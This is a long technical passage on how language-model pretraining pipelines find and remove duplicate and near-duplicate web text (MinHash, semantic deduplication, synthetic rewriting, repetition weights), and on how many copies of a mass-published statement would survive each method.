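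Templates can produce false matches too. Two pages on one site might share 600 words of template and each have a different 100-word notice. Their J is about 0.75, so they would probably match even though the notices have nothing in common. *Is This a Good Title?* (2010) reports an older finding by Monika Henzinger that two methods of detecting near-duplicates worked well on pages from different sites but not on pages from the same site. Shared templates may help explain this. Copies of a statement are easier to detect when they are published across many sites.

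Broder proposed a second measure, containment, that ignores surrounding text. It is the number of shared shingles divided by the total in one document. The statement's containment in either page is 1, however long the menus are. But a fixed-size signature can estimate only resemblance. Estimating containment accurately takes a signature that grows with the document, which is a serious drawback at web scale.

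Developers use containment when they have a short list of texts to protect. The *Beam Model Technical Report*, from the AI company Reflection, describes removing any training document that contains at least 30% of the distinct 13-token runs in a test item. A test question therefore counts as a match even when it sits inside a long document. The same pipeline uses MinHash signatures to find near-duplicates, but these can miss a short text surrounded by other material.

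### How matches become clusters

Once the software has found matching pairs, it groups the documents into clusters of duplicates. Penedo and colleagues used transitive clustering, so if A matches B and B matches C, all three go into one cluster, even if A and C never matched. They kept one document from each cluster at random.

Two documents can each be similar to a third without being similar to each other. Broder points out that consecutive versions of a paper may be roughly the same while version 100 is far from version 1. Transitive clustering would put all hundred versions in one cluster if each matched the next.

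This helps developers remove a mass-published text, because edited copies can be linked through the original. At an edit rate of 2%, a copy has a J of about 0.82 with the original but only 0.69 with another copy edited in different places. With FineWeb's settings, two such copies match directly only about half the time. But if the original is in the collection, about 97% of the copies match it and join its cluster.

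The number of copies that survive is hard to calculate because matches between copies are not independent. At an edit rate of 5%, two copies match with a probability of about 1.5%. If matches were independent, a copy compared with 10,000 others would almost certainly match at least one of them, and nearly all the copies would merge. But every comparison involving a given copy uses the same signature, so a copy whose edits fell on the wrong shingles may match none of the others.

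If the original and 10,000 copies edited at a rate of 5% go through deduplication together, roughly 1,500 to 7,000 documents would remain. The lower limit counts the copies that cannot match any other copy. Assuming that different sites chose different replacement words, a copy can match another only if it has a band in which all eight minima come from shingles that survived the editing. Each minimum comes from a surviving shingle with probability 0.77, and all eight do with probability 0.13, so about 15% of copies have no such band among their 14. The upper limit applies if the 70% of copies that do not match the original also do not match each other. At an edit rate of 10%, the range is about 8,100 to 9,900, and at 2% no more than about 350 documents would remain.

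Transitive clustering can also merge too much. In *Syntactic Clustering of the Web*, Broder, Glassman and colleagues found that shingles shared by more than 1,000 documents were nearly all machine-generated. Some of these shingles made unrelated pages look alike, so the team ignored all shingles that common. Taken literally, that rule would also have excluded the shingles of a statement on 10,000 lightly edited pages. At a threshold of 50% resemblance, the team's clusters contained 12.3 million of the 30 million pages.

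The choice of which document to keep affects which version of a text the model is trained on. A random choice could keep any version of the statement. *SomaliWeb v1* keeps the longest document in each cluster, which would tend to favour the page with the most leftover template text.

Developers can also record how many copies each document had. *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026), which describes a corpus of European Portuguese, keeps one document per cluster but gives it a weight that rises with the cluster's size. Developers who train on the corpus can use the weights to upsample documents that had many copies. The weights are capped for very large clusters, which the paper treats as a sign of spam or standard text. A statement published on 10,000 pages would probably reach the cap, but it could still count for more than a text published once.

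### Checking the candidates

Many pipelines use bands only to find candidate pairs, then compare each pair more closely. *Mix, MinHash, and Match* (2025) uses the same 14 bands of 8 hashes as FineWeb, but also requires an estimated similarity above 0.8. *SomaliWeb v1* computes the exact Jaccard similarity and requires at least 0.8. Both then apply transitive clustering to the pairs that pass.

With a check at 0.8, the typical copy of the edited statement fails at an edit rate of 5% even if a band matches, because its J with the original is 0.63. At 2%, the typical copy passes against the original, but two copies with edits in different places do not pass against each other. Nearly all of these copies would therefore survive unless the original were also in the collection, in which case nearly all would merge.

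Ettinger and colleagues divided Olmo 3's documents into 32 shards and linked the matches within each shard into groups. For groups of fewer than 500 documents, they computed J for every pair and built the final clusters from the results. That would take too many comparisons for larger groups, so for those they used a stricter arrangement of 200 bands of 31 hashes. By the formula, this arrangement catches about 18% of pairs at a J of 0.8, 73% at 0.85 and over 99.9% at 0.9. The whole near-duplicate step removed 24% of the documents that remained after exact matching.

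Reflection's pipeline checks candidates by edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into the other, relative to their length. This can differ greatly from J. Replacing 5% of the words lowers J to 0.63, but the edit distance is only 5%, so an edit-distance check could confirm pairs that a Jaccard check at 0.8 would reject, as long as MinHash has suggested them first. If someone swaps the two halves of the statement, J stays near 0.99 because only the shingles at the join change, but the edit distance is very large because half the text has moved.

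The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes a pipeline that prioritizes speed and finding as many duplicates as possible, and accepts some false matches in return. The pipeline sometimes skips the edit-distance check for very long documents and highly repetitive clusters, and removes the documents ranked lower by source and quality. A statement on 10,000 pages could well form a highly repetitive cluster, and the pipeline might then remove variants that the full check would have kept.

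Near-duplicate removal cut Reflection's web text, excluding languages other than English, from 111 trillion tokens to 52.7 trillion. The losses ranged from 36% for mathematical pages to 53% for general English pages. Reflection had already removed exact copies, so these figures show how much repetition exact-match hashing leaves behind.

### Missed pairs and false matches

*FOLD* (Bore, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) measured how many near-duplicates a standard MinHash pipeline misses. Comparing the signatures of every pair of documents in a set of 3 million from Common Crawl took five days. The standard pipeline took two hours and found 92% of the near-duplicates with a similarity of at least 0.7. That is good enough for most purposes, but missing one in twelve still leaves many near-duplicates in a corpus of billions of documents.

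Scanning can introduce accidental edits that keep MinHash from detecting duplicates. Kocur removed 418 near-duplicates from 298,102 documents, but warns that a clean transcription and a scan of the same work can share too little wording to match. The scans had errors in 0.68% of characters in legible passages. At that rate, about 4% of six-letter words would contain an error, which is enough to push J below 0.7 even before counting spelling differences between editions.

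Near-duplicates are also harder to detect when the documents are short. A 30-word notice has 26 five-word shingles, and changing one word in the middle removes five of them. J falls to 0.68, and with FineWeb's settings the chance of a match is slightly under half. Changing a single word in a social media post or brief product description can therefore reduce the chance of a match more than a dozen changes in a long article.

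False matches are harder to count because two documents can match correctly under the rule, and removing one can still lose something important. If a site inserts "not" into the statement's main claim, the altered copy's J with the original is about 0.985. The two will almost certainly be in the same cluster, and the developer may keep either one. The same applies to a news article and a corrected version that changes one figure.

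SimHash, another way of comparing signatures, has worked particularly poorly on long documents. As *DotHash* (2023) describes it, the software assigns each shingle a random list of +1s and −1s and adds up the lists for all the shingles in a document. It then turns each positive total into a 1 and every other total into a 0. Similar documents should produce strings of bits that differ in only a few places. Google's crawler used SimHash because there is a fast way to find all the strings within a few bits of a given one.

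Laurençon and colleagues first used SimHash for the web part of the ROOTS corpus, with six-word shingles and a limit of four differing bits. It marked about 0.7% of documents as near-duplicates on average, but they found false matches among long documents. They attribute these to SimHash working much like a word count, which ignores word order. For documents longer than 6,000 characters, roughly 1,000 English words, they stopped using SimHash for removal and searched for long shared passages instead.

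The 600-word statement is below that length, but a limit of four bits is strict. Replacing 2% of the words at random would change about ten bits on average in a 64-bit string, a common length. SimHash would miss most such copies, while FineWeb's version of MinHash would match 97% of them to the original.

### Comparing new documents with an existing corpus

With the methods described so far, a developer collects all the documents and then deduplicates them together. But new crawl snapshots keep arriving, and repeating the whole process for each one takes a lot of computation. Two systems from 2026 instead compare new documents with those already in a corpus.

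*PUFFER* (Yang, Aldape and Millidge, 2026) describes a near-duplicate removal system that the AI company Zyphra has used on more than 30 billion documents. It stores the band values of earlier documents in sorted files on disk. When a new release arrives, PUFFER first removes near-duplicates within it, then removes any document that shares a band value with the stored history. With 16 bands, the index takes 128 bytes per document. Building it for a billion documents took about an hour and three quarters, not counting the time to compute the signatures.

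PUFFER avoids transitive clustering because common template text would create enormous clusters. Within a release, it keeps the earliest document in each group that shares a band value. Suppose A and C both match B but not each other. PUFFER keeps only B if B comes first, but keeps both A and C if B comes last, whereas transitive clustering would keep only one of the three. The number of edited copies left can therefore depend on the order in which the software reads them.

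Comparing with the stored history also favours old text over new. If a statement entered the corpus in an earlier release, PUFFER will probably remove unchanged copies from every later release, however many sites publish them. It may also remove a corrected version whose wording is nearly the same. Keeping the copy with the latest crawl date, as the Olmo team did, would favour new text instead.

FOLD, a system by Bore and colleagues, links each admitted document to others with similar signatures. For a new document, it follows these links to find the closest matches and rejects the document if any of them is too similar. In tests with up to 30 million documents, it found 94% to 97% of the near-duplicates that the standard pipeline found, at up to eight times the speed. If FOLD misses a near-duplicate, it adds that document to the corpus and then rejects later documents that resemble it too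 closely. Bore and colleagues treat texts with the same meaning but different wording as a separate problem.

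## Recognising the same message in different words

The third premise of the common argument is that deduplication does not reduce differently worded texts with the same message to a single copy. This holds for MinHash but is less certain for semantic deduplication, which uses embeddings to compare documents by meaning. An embedding is a list of several hundred numbers that a neural network computes from a text. Texts with similar content tend to get similar lists, even when they have few words in common.

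### Comparing embeddings

Recent pipelines that use semantic deduplication mostly follow a method from Abbas, Tirumala and colleagues (2023), in *SemDeDup*. For text, they ran each document through a language model with 125 million parameters and took the model's internal values at the last token as the embedding. A standard clustering algorithm, k-means, then sorted the embeddings into 11,000 groups of near neighbours. Within each group they calculated the cosine similarity of every pair:

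cos(u, v) = u · v / (|u| |v|)

The cosine similarity of two embeddings is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. If embeddings had only two numbers, (3, 4) and (4, 3) would have a similarity of 24/25, or 0.96. With a threshold of 0.95, the software would treat two documents with these embeddings as duplicates and keep one.

Sorting into groups first makes the method practical, since *k* groups of equal size cut the number of comparisons by a factor of *k*, but the software misses any duplicates that land in different groups. The threshold is also somewhat arbitrary, because Abbas and colleagues adjusted it by hand for each dataset until they had removed as much as they wanted.

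They tested the method on parts of C4. A small model trained on 80% of the documents did as well as one trained on the 96% that remained after Lee and colleagues removed near-duplicates. Models trained for longer on the reduced data matched the full-data result with 10% to 15% less computation. At strict thresholds, the method mostly removed pages made from a shared template, with a different place or name in each. At looser thresholds, it also removed advertisements for Nike shoes that didn't share a template.

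Tirumala, Simig and colleagues (2023), in *D4*, applied the method after MinHash and then discarded the most typical of the remaining documents. Their 6.7-billion-parameter model matched the baseline's performance with about 20% fewer training steps. By 2023 there was fair evidence, though from small models, that comparing wording misses a good deal of repetition that could be removed.

### Practice in 2025 and 2026

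*GLM-4.5* (2025), the report on a 355-billion-parameter model, describes semantic deduplication of web pages. The developers had found many template-generated pages that MinHash could not remove and that their quality classifier scored highly. These pages mattered because the model was trained on the top-scoring tier more than three times. *GLM-5* (2026) builds on the same web pipeline, presumably including this step.

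In *CuraWeb*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) at the Chinese company Meituan started from twelve years of Common Crawl. MinHash cut their filtered collection from 23.3 billion documents to 8 billion, and the semantic step cut it by a further 19.4%, to 6.4 billion. They describe two main kinds of repetition that MinHash had missed. One was template pages, such as tax calculators for different jurisdictions, in clusters of up to hundreds of thousands. The other was repeated captures of a page whose content had changed a little between crawls. Neither kind is a deliberately rewritten message, so the 19.4% is weak evidence of how many rewritten texts the semantic step would catch.

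The method also makes many mistakes. Li and colleagues had GPT-4o judge pairs at different levels of similarity, and more than a third of the pairs in the highest band were not duplicates. They therefore replaced the single threshold with a points system. Each match adds points to a document, and the software removes the document once its total passes 10.

| Cosine similarity | Points per match | Wrong matches, judging by one pair | Wrong matches with the points system |
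|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99–1.00 | 8 | 37.5% | 28.0% |
| 0.98–0.99 | 7 | 34.8% | 21.9% |
| 0.96–0.98 | 6 | 42.2% | 23.1% |
| 0.95–0.96 | 5 | 54.5% | 29.7% |
| 0.94–0.95 | 4 | 65.8% | 35.5% |
| 0.92–0.94 | 3 | 71.6% | 34.5% |
| 0.90–0.92 | 2 | 85.0% | 44.4% |

If the rates in the last column hold across the corpus, between 340 and 690 million of the 1.55 billion documents the step removed were not duplicates. Models with 3 billion parameters still did better with the step than without it.

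Under the points system, a paraphrase with one close match gets at most 8 points and stays. But six matches in the lowest band are enough to remove a document, and if 10,000 reworded versions of the statement resemble one another even weakly, each could have thousands of matches. Publishing more versions therefore makes each one more likely to be removed. Paraphrases that keep the order and genre of the original seem more likely to be removed than auxiliary views, which might fall below 0.90 or into other groups.

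Most published pipelines for whole web corpora don't include semantic deduplication. The pipelines described for Olmo 3 and in the *Beam Model Technical Report* compare only wording. *FineWeb2* (2025), which covers web text in many languages, relies on MinHash. Bore and colleagues call near-duplicate matching "the dominant technique" for cleaning text corpora. NVIDIA offers semantic deduplication as a ready-made tool, but some of its use is on much smaller collections. *ManufactuBERT* (2025), for example, applies it to text about manufacturing and ends up with 4.5 million documents. The third premise therefore holds for most published pipelines.

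Compute probably isn't the main obstacle. Deduplicating 440 million images took Abbas and colleagues about 110 processor-hours, under 1% of the compute for their training run. That run went through the images 32 times, so deduplication took 29% as much compute as a single pass, which is a fairer comparison for language models. But an embedding model for text can be far smaller than the model being trained. By the usual rule of thumb, running a model takes two operations per parameter per token and training takes six. Embedding Olmo 3's 8 trillion tokens of deduplicated web text with a 300-million-parameter model would then take about 0.5% as much compute as pretraining the larger Olmo 3 model, not counting clustering.

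The pipeline in *Nemotron-CC-Math* embeds every document with a 32-billion-parameter model to find matches with test questions, which removed less than 0.002% of documents, but it deduplicates with MinHash. Since the pipeline already computes the embeddings, the risk of deleting good documents seems a likelier reason than expense for caution about using them to deduplicate.

Developers may have more reason to accept that risk as models improve. In *Scale Dependent Data Duplication*, Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026) altered 1,000 educational web pages in several ways, including translating them into Chinese, French and German. They then compared the parameter changes that each version would cause in training. In weaker models, the effects of a page and its altered version were often no more alike than those of two unrelated English pages. In stronger models, the effects were consistently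 more alike. Kazdan and colleagues conclude that as models become more capable, repeating the same meaning becomes more wasteful, as repeating the exact text is. Rewordings can still affect a model's opinions, because many similar changes can add up.

### Ten thousand reporters and one author

If 10,000 people independently report that a dam has failed, their reports are much better evidence than 10,000 versions of the same report by one author, so a developer would ideally treat the two collections very differently. If each person is twice as likely to report a failure when the dam has failed as when it hasn't, reports from ten independent people multiply the odds of a failure by 2^10, or 1,024, while ten versions from one author multiply them by only 2.

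Abbas and colleagues distinguish "semantic duplicates", which come from the same source, from "semantically redundant" items, which overlap in information but have different origins. Two crops of one photograph are semantic duplicates, while photographs of two golden retrievers in two parks are semantically redundant. They expected to find mostly semantic duplicates with strict thresholds, and to reach redundant items with looser ones.

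For texts, similarity is a weaker guide to origin. Independent witnesses usually notice different things, contradict one another and make different mistakes, while one author's versions tend to share the same facts and omissions. Comparing the texts could detect some of this. But when many honest reporters work from the same police statement, their articles may be more alike than an inventive author's versions. The two collections could even contain exactly the same 10,000 texts. Any method that uses only the texts would then give the same answer for both, so better embeddings cannot fully solve the problem.

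Kazdan and colleagues also define semantic duplicates without reference to authorship. They model a document as a meaning combined with a surface form, and two documents are semantic duplicates if they have the same meaning and different forms. If the meaning is "the dam failed", each collection consists of 10,000 duplicates. A developer who sets the threshold loosely enough to collapse the single author's versions may therefore also delete most of the corroboration for a real event.

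Information from outside the text would help:

- **Domains.** Every capture comes with a web address. If 9,000 of the 10,000 versions sit on one site, they probably have one source. If each is on its own domain, the addresses alone settle little.
- **Dates.** A sudden burst of similar texts can indicate coordination, but real disasters also produce thousands of reports within hours. A crawl date is also a poor substitute for a publication date, because the crawler may arrive weeks later.
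- **Ownership.** This is probably the most informative of the three and the hardest to get, since a crawl doesn't record who owns a site. It can still mislead. Local newspapers with one owner may employ reporters who work separately, and 10,000 supporters who each reword an organisation's model letter are separate people with one source.

Together these would let a developer estimate, with a good deal of error, how many independent sources are behind a claim. Ettinger and colleagues use addresses and crawl dates for other purposes, but neither they nor Li and colleagues describe using such information to judge whether similar texts are independent.

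### Paraphrases that developers make themselves

Rewriting also weakens the contrast between copying and varying. Many developers now have a language model rewrite the documents they keep, so a text that survives in one copy often reaches the model being trained in more than one wording.

*BeyondWeb* (2025), from the data-curation company DatologyAI, traces the practice to Maini and colleagues, who in 2024 used smaller models to rewrite web pages in other formats, such as questions and answers. According to *BeyondWeb*, this made pretraining more than three times as fast. The company calls rewriting the dominant approach to synthetic pretraining data in 2025 and says the developers of models including Kimi K2, Qwen-2.5, Grok and GPT-5 report using it or benefiting from it. DatologyAI sells this kind of curation, so it has an interest in the claim, but the open documentation also suggests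 wide use.

Su, Kong and colleagues (2024), in *Nemotron-CC*, explain the process most clearly. They work at NVIDIA and first removed near-duplicates and repeated passages from Common Crawl text. A model with 12 billion parameters then rewrote each document in the top quality tier in five ways:

- an article in the style of Wikipedia
- a shorter, clearer version
- a passage containing only the useful knowledge
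- a list of key facts
- a set of questions with answers, added to the end of the original passage

This turned 451 billion tokens into about 1.5 trillion new ones. Documents in the lowest tier got only the Wikipedia treatment, which was meant to clean them up.

If deduplication reduced the 10,000 identical statements to one, and that one reached the top tier, the corpus would contain the original and five rewrites. Most of the rewrites are closer to auxiliary views than to paraphrases, and the question-and-answer version also repeats the original wording. Someone who published a single text would therefore have several versions of it in the training data without having written the others.

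Nemotron-CC used the five prompts only on its top tier, which held about 13% of its tokens. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) extends them to the next tier, which held another 12%, and adds 2.1 trillion tokens this way. Its developers also translated pages from nine languages into English and rewrote the best of them, so a statement published only in Polish or Russian could reach a model as several English texts. After training had begun, they found that their classifiers had given high scores to some uninformative translations, including advertisements, so promotional text can evidently get through at times.

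NVIDIA releases much of this data, so its rewrites also reach other developers' models. *Motif 3* (2026) reports that about 70% of its 12.5 trillion pretraining tokens come from NVIDIA's collection. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) takes most of its web text from the same source, repeating the best and the synthetic tiers several times and leaving out the large medium-quality ones. In NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), filtered and synthetic web text together make up about 49% of the tokens in the first phase of pretraining. Other teams are also producing rewritten text. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) compares ways of rewriting web text and uses the best to produce a dataset of 486 billion tokens.

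The developer's rewriting doesn't remove the numerical advantage of publishing many texts. If all 10,000 separately worded texts survived and reached the top tier, they would become 60,000 documents, against six for the copied statement, so the ratio would still be 10,000 to one. The objection is strongest if a model gains most from the first few rewordings, because the developer then produces those even for the copied statement.

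The rewrites may also lose part of the message. Su and colleagues told their model to preserve facts and concrete details such as numbers, and in one prompt they told it to disregard uninformative content. A statistic therefore seems more likely to survive than a slogan or an opinion. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026), rewrites in the style of Wikipedia averaged 708 tokens, compared with 1,243 for the web documents in the source corpus, partly because the developers capped the length of the rewrites.

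A model's rewrites are also less varied than their number suggests. Kazdan and colleagues measured how close in meaning each document was to its nearest neighbour as a corpus grew. In ordinary educational web text, close neighbours became much more common than the earlier trend predicted once the corpus passed roughly ten million documents. In an entirely model-written corpus, this happened at about a tenth of that size.

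## How many copies survive

Besides recognising copies, the developer has to decide which documents to compare with one another and how to use the number of copies found. For the 600-word statement published on 10,000 sites, these decisions can matter more than the matching method. The same MinHash settings can leave one copy or 20, depending on which documents are compared, and the developer may then train the model on a surviving copy ten times or not at all.

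### Matching across all snapshots or within each one

Penedo and colleagues built FineWeb from about 36 trillion tokens of filtered English text, taken from 96 crawl snapshots. They first ran MinHash across the whole collection, working back from the newest snapshot and removing every document that matched one from a newer snapshot. The oldest snapshots lost up to 90% of their text, and 4 trillion tokens remained.

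Removing near-duplicates helped much less than the researchers had expected. Models with 1.7 billion parameters, trained on 350 billion tokens sampled from the remaining text, scored only a little better than models trained on text with all its duplicates, and far below models trained on the RefinedWeb corpus.

To find out why, the team trained two models on text from one late 2013 snapshot. The first used the 31 billion tokens that had survived matching. The second used the text that matching had removed, which came to 171 billion tokens after the team took out the copies within it. The model trained on the removed text did better. Inspection showed that the surviving text contained more advertisements, keyword lists and badly formatted passages.

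The order of processing probably explains much of this. If a page from 2013 was still online years later, its old capture matched a newer one and the software removed the old one. The text left over from 2013 had not been found again by any later crawl, and much of it seems to have been short-lived junk. The better pages were still in the corpus, but each now counted only once. Suppose a useful page appears in 50 snapshots and 50 junk pages appear in one snapshot each. Removing duplicates reduces the useful page's share from half the documents to one in 51.

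Penedo and colleagues then ran MinHash on each snapshot separately. This left 20 trillion tokens, and models trained on a sample of them matched RefinedWeb's scores. They hypothesize that most of the benefit of deduplication comes from removing clusters of hundreds of thousands of documents, and that removing documents from clusters of fewer than about 100, roughly the number of snapshots, may do harm. Keeping only one capture of each web address across the 20 trillion tokens removed 71.5% of the text and made the models worse.

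Removing duplicates within each snapshot separately reduces its 10,000 captures of the statement to one, so 20 copies survive from 20 snapshots. The same number would survive if only one site had published the statement and the crawler had captured it every time. The number of surviving copies depends on how many snapshots contain the statement, so the other 9,999 sites add no copies in this case.

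Extra copies do help if the crawler misses pages, which it often does, because each snapshot is only a sample of the web. Suppose it captures any given page in one snapshot out of ten. Over 20 snapshots, a single site would supply about two captures, while 10,000 sites would almost certainly supply at least one in every snapshot. Mass publication would therefore raise the number of survivors from about two to 20, a small gain for 10,000 times as many pages.

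A model may also train on only some of the surviving copies. Penedo and colleagues simulated an extreme case with 100 identical snapshots of 200 billion tokens each. In a random sample of 1 billion tokens, almost every document appeared only once. In a sample of 1 trillion tokens, most appeared more than once. The expected number of appearances is the number of copies multiplied by the share of the corpus that the developer uses. A model trained on a random 5.9 trillion of the 20 trillion tokens would train on about six of the statement's 20 copies.

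The same arithmetic weakens the case for matching within snapshots. The test models were trained on less than 2% of the corpus, so a document with a copy in all 96 snapshots would have appeared fewer than two times on average in their training data. It would appear 96 times if a model were trained on all 20 trillion tokens, and the experiment did not measure how much that repetition would hurt performance.

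Developers still disagree in 2026 about how widely to match documents. Laguna's developers prefer matching within snapshots. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes a single process that removes duplicates within sources and across the whole data mixture, and the developers run it regularly as new data comes in. *Fine PT-PT Web* describes two rounds of matching for 71 collections from the Portuguese Web Archive, some crawled daily. Matching within each collection cut 731 million documents to 148 million. A quality filter and a second round of matching across collections then cut 176 billion tokens to 41 billion, though the paper does not separate their effects.

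### Olmo 3's three stages

Ettinger and colleagues combined wide and narrow comparisons in the three stages described earlier. The first stage, exact matching, took two passes. Below, the count after the first pass is calculated from their percentages.

| Step | Range of comparison | Documents before | Documents after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact text, first pass | Each snapshot | 38.7 billion | about 29.4 billion |
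| Exact text, second pass | Whole collection | about 29.4 billion | 12.7 billion |
| MinHash | Each of 32 shards | 12.7 billion | 9.8 billion |
| Suffix arrays | Each of 56 shards | 9.8 billion | 9.7 billion |

The second pass removed almost twice as many documents as the first, so most exact repetition in Olmo 3's data was between snapshots. This fits the idea that much of it came from repeated captures of unchanged pages. The suffix-array step removed few whole documents but took out 14% of the text.

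If the extraction program returns exactly the same text from all 10,000 sites, the first pass reduces the 200,000 captures to 20, one per snapshot, and the second pass reduces those to one. The shards matter only when the copies differ slightly, for example because each includes its site's footer. The team ran MinHash on each shard independently and describes no later comparison between shards, so copies in different shards could all survive.

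How many would survive depends on how the documents were divided up, and the paper gives only the approximate size of the shards. Suppose the assignment was random and MinHash finds every match within a shard. If *C* copies fall into *N* shards and one survives in each shard that has any, the expected number of survivors is

*N* × (1 − (1 − 1/*N*)^*C*)

With 32 shards, two copies both survive 97% of the time. Ten copies leave about nine, 100 leave about 31, and 10,000 leave 32.

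Documents may not have been assigned to shards at random. The MinHash step removed 24% of the documents, and with random shards even a corpus made up entirely of clusters of 20 would lose only about 25%. Either very large clusters were common, or related pages tended to land in the same shard. If each shard covered a run of consecutive snapshots, the statement's 20 snapshots would span about seven shards, and about seven copies would survive. If the software had grouped documents by content, one copy might survive.

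The suffix-array step could then remove some of the 32 copies left by random sharding. It looks for passages of at least 500 bytes, roughly 80 English words, that occur more than once in a shard. The statement is about 3,600 bytes long, so any two copies in the same shard would match. The paper's main text says that at least one occurrence of each repeated passage stays, but the appendix describes removing all of them. If the copies are randomly assigned to 56 shards, about 25 full copies would survive under the main text's rule and about 18 under the appendix's. So a pipeline that its makers describe as aggressive could leave around 20 copies of a statement if the pages differ only in their footers.

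The Olmo team then ignores the number of copies and repeats or drops each surviving document according to its quality score. In tests with one-billion-parameter models, giving the best text the most repeats worked better than keeping a fixed top share and repeating all of it equally. Near-identical copies would probably get similar scores. If 18 to 25 copies all reached the top 5%, which the published example curve repeats seven times, the statement would appear in the training data more than 100 times. If they all fell in the bottom 40%, it would not appear at all.

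A highly rated page may also come up again in midtraining, where selected web pages supply 22.4 billion of the 100 billion tokens.

### Repeating what the web repeats

Other developers record how many copies of each document they find and use that count to decide how often to repeat it. For *TxT360*, Tang, Ranjan and colleagues (2024) removed duplicates across 99 Common Crawl snapshots and 14 curated sources, such as court opinions and patents, which left about 5 trillion tokens. They consider this text a poor training mixture in its raw proportions, and offer a recipe that repeats some documents and brings the total to more than 15 trillion tokens.

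Under the recipe, a document with 2 to 5 copies appears three times, one with 6 to 100 copies appears five times, one with 101 to 1,000 appears eight times, and one with more than 1,000 appears ten times. The statement, with its 200,000 captures, would appear ten times. If one site had published it and the crawler had captured it 20 times, it would appear five times, so publishing on 10,000 sites instead of one would only double the number of appearances.

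A large copy count can mean that many sites carried a text or that one site kept it online for years. Tang and colleagues explain their format with a sample record, a 2017 blog post about LG televisions that has 166 copies from 57 snapshots. That is about three copies per snapshot, so most of the count probably comes from repeated crawling. The recipe would include the post eight times in a model's training data.

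The dataset usually records both the number of copies and the number of snapshots, so a developer could distinguish a text that stayed on one site for six years from one that appeared on 10,000 sites for a month. The published weights use only the number of copies.

*K2-V2* (2025) describes a 70-billion-parameter model from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, trained mostly on this data with the same weights. The developers call the number of years a document persists "a simple but effective quality signal". They found that clusters of 1,000 or more documents usually contain standard text such as disclaimers and terms and conditions, which gets the most repeats under these weights.

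This probably did little damage to the model, because documents with more than 1,000 copies make up less than 0.01% of its pretraining mixture. Ten appearances of the statement would be about 8,000 tokens out of roughly 12 trillion, or one in 1.5 billion. So a text can have a high repeat weight and still make up a tiny share of the training data.

The K2 team also chose which copy would represent each cluster, preferring curated sources to Common Crawl and newer documents to older ones. This choice affects repetition as well as wording, because documents from outside Common Crawl appear only twice if they had any copies. Suppose thousands of websites reproduce the abstract of a medical paper. If all the copies matched, the version from the research database PubMed would represent them and appear twice in the training data, whereas a web copy would appear ten times if there were no PubMed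 version.

Pages that passed a stricter quality filter also went into the mixture in another form, with machine-written questions and answers added at the end. A statement on a highly rated page could therefore appear more than ten times.

### Why the largest clusters may deserve less repetition

*FineWeb2*, which covers more than 1,000 languages but not English, argues against the weights of Tang and colleagues. Clusters tend to be smaller in smaller collections, so fixed limits such as 100 or 1,000 copies do not carry over from one language to another. The paper also reports that the most heavily copied documents are generally worse than average, so repeating them most seems backwards.

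They matched documents across all snapshots within each language and recorded the size of every cluster. They then checked what share of the documents at each cluster size failed their quality filters. In French, the filters rejected an above-average share of both the documents with no copies and the most heavily copied ones, and a smaller share of those in between. Most of the other languages they checked had the same U-shaped pattern, although its position shifted with the size of the collection.

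The weights follow from these rejection rates. The cluster size with the lowest rate gets a weight of 10, so its documents appear ten times. Every cluster size with a rate above the overall average gets a weight of 1, and the remaining sizes get weights in between. For several languages, the team had also trained models on text from different ranges of cluster size, and the results agreed closely with the rejection rates. Repeating documents by these weights generally improved the models, even in languages where deduplication alone had helped little.

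The statement would almost certainly be among the most heavily copied texts, so its weight would probably be 1. The weight depends only on the size of the cluster, so a carefully written statement would get the same weight as a cookie notice with as many copies. If the statement appeared on only one site for 20 snapshots, its cluster might well fall in the favoured middle range, and the model would then be trained on it more often.

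This seems better supported than fixed weights, but the evidence is still limited. The filters check features such as length, repeated phrases and common words, so they are a rough guide to whether a page is worth reading and don't measure whether it is true. The test models had about 1.5 billion parameters. *Fine PT-PT Web*, whose pipeline builds on this one, takes a middle course by capping the weights.

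### Agreement between datasets

*Mix, MinHash, and Match* draws on several research groups' filtered web datasets in the same languages and keeps a document only if at least two of the datasets contain it. The reasoning is that each group's filters make different mistakes, so a page that passes several sets of filters is more likely to be good. Copies within one dataset do not count towards the two, which should make the method less sensitive to mass publication.

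For Arabic, the combined datasets held 177.8 billion tokens after MinHash, and 54.1 billion of these came from documents found in at least two datasets. A model trained on this smaller part scored 0.161 on a set of tests, against 0.154 for one trained on ArabicWeb24, the best single Arabic dataset. For Turkish, the gain over *FineWeb2* was 5.5%. Selecting documents that appear in more than one dataset can therefore identify good text, but it also misses a lot of it, since nearly 94% of ArabicWeb24's documents had no match in the other datasets.

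The datasets are also less independent than the argument requires. CulturaX was made partly from the multilingual version of C4, so much of the 9 billion tokens of Arabic text they share may have come from C4 in the first place. Several of the other datasets also draw on Common Crawl.

Mass publication could still help a text indirectly, by giving it more chances to enter each dataset. Suppose two datasets each include any given page with 1% probability, independently of each other. A text on one page has a one in 10,000 chance of being in both, while a text on 1,000 pages is almost certain to be in both, even if no developer judged it better.

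### The statement under each rule

The table below shows how many times the statement would appear in the training data under each rule. For comparison, it also includes the same statement on a single site and 10,000 separately worded texts on 10,000 sites.

The figures assume that the crawler captures every page in all 20 snapshots, that every capture passes the quality filters, and that extraction returns only the article. They also assume that MinHash finds every copy of the statement but matches none of the separately worded texts with one another. Apart from the rules listed, the developer does not remove repeated passages or match texts by meaning, and it trains once on everything that remains.

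| Rule | Statement on one site | Same statement on 10,000 sites | 10,000 separately worded texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No matching | 20 | 200,000 | 200,000 |
| URL matching | 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| MinHash across all snapshots | 1 | 1 | 10,000 |
| MinHash within each snapshot (FineWeb) | 20 | about 20 | 200,000 |
| Exact matching, then repetition by quality (Olmo 3) | 0 to 7 | 0 to 7 | 0 to 70,000 |
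| MinHash across all snapshots, then the weights of Tang and colleagues | 5 | 10 | 50,000 |
| MinHash across all snapshots, then *FineWeb2*'s weights | 1 to 10 | probably 1 | 10,000 to 100,000 |

The *FineWeb2* row applies the paper's rule to any language, although *FineWeb2* used it only on languages other than English. The Olmo 3 row depends heavily on clean extraction, since leftover footers could raise the middle figure to more than 100.

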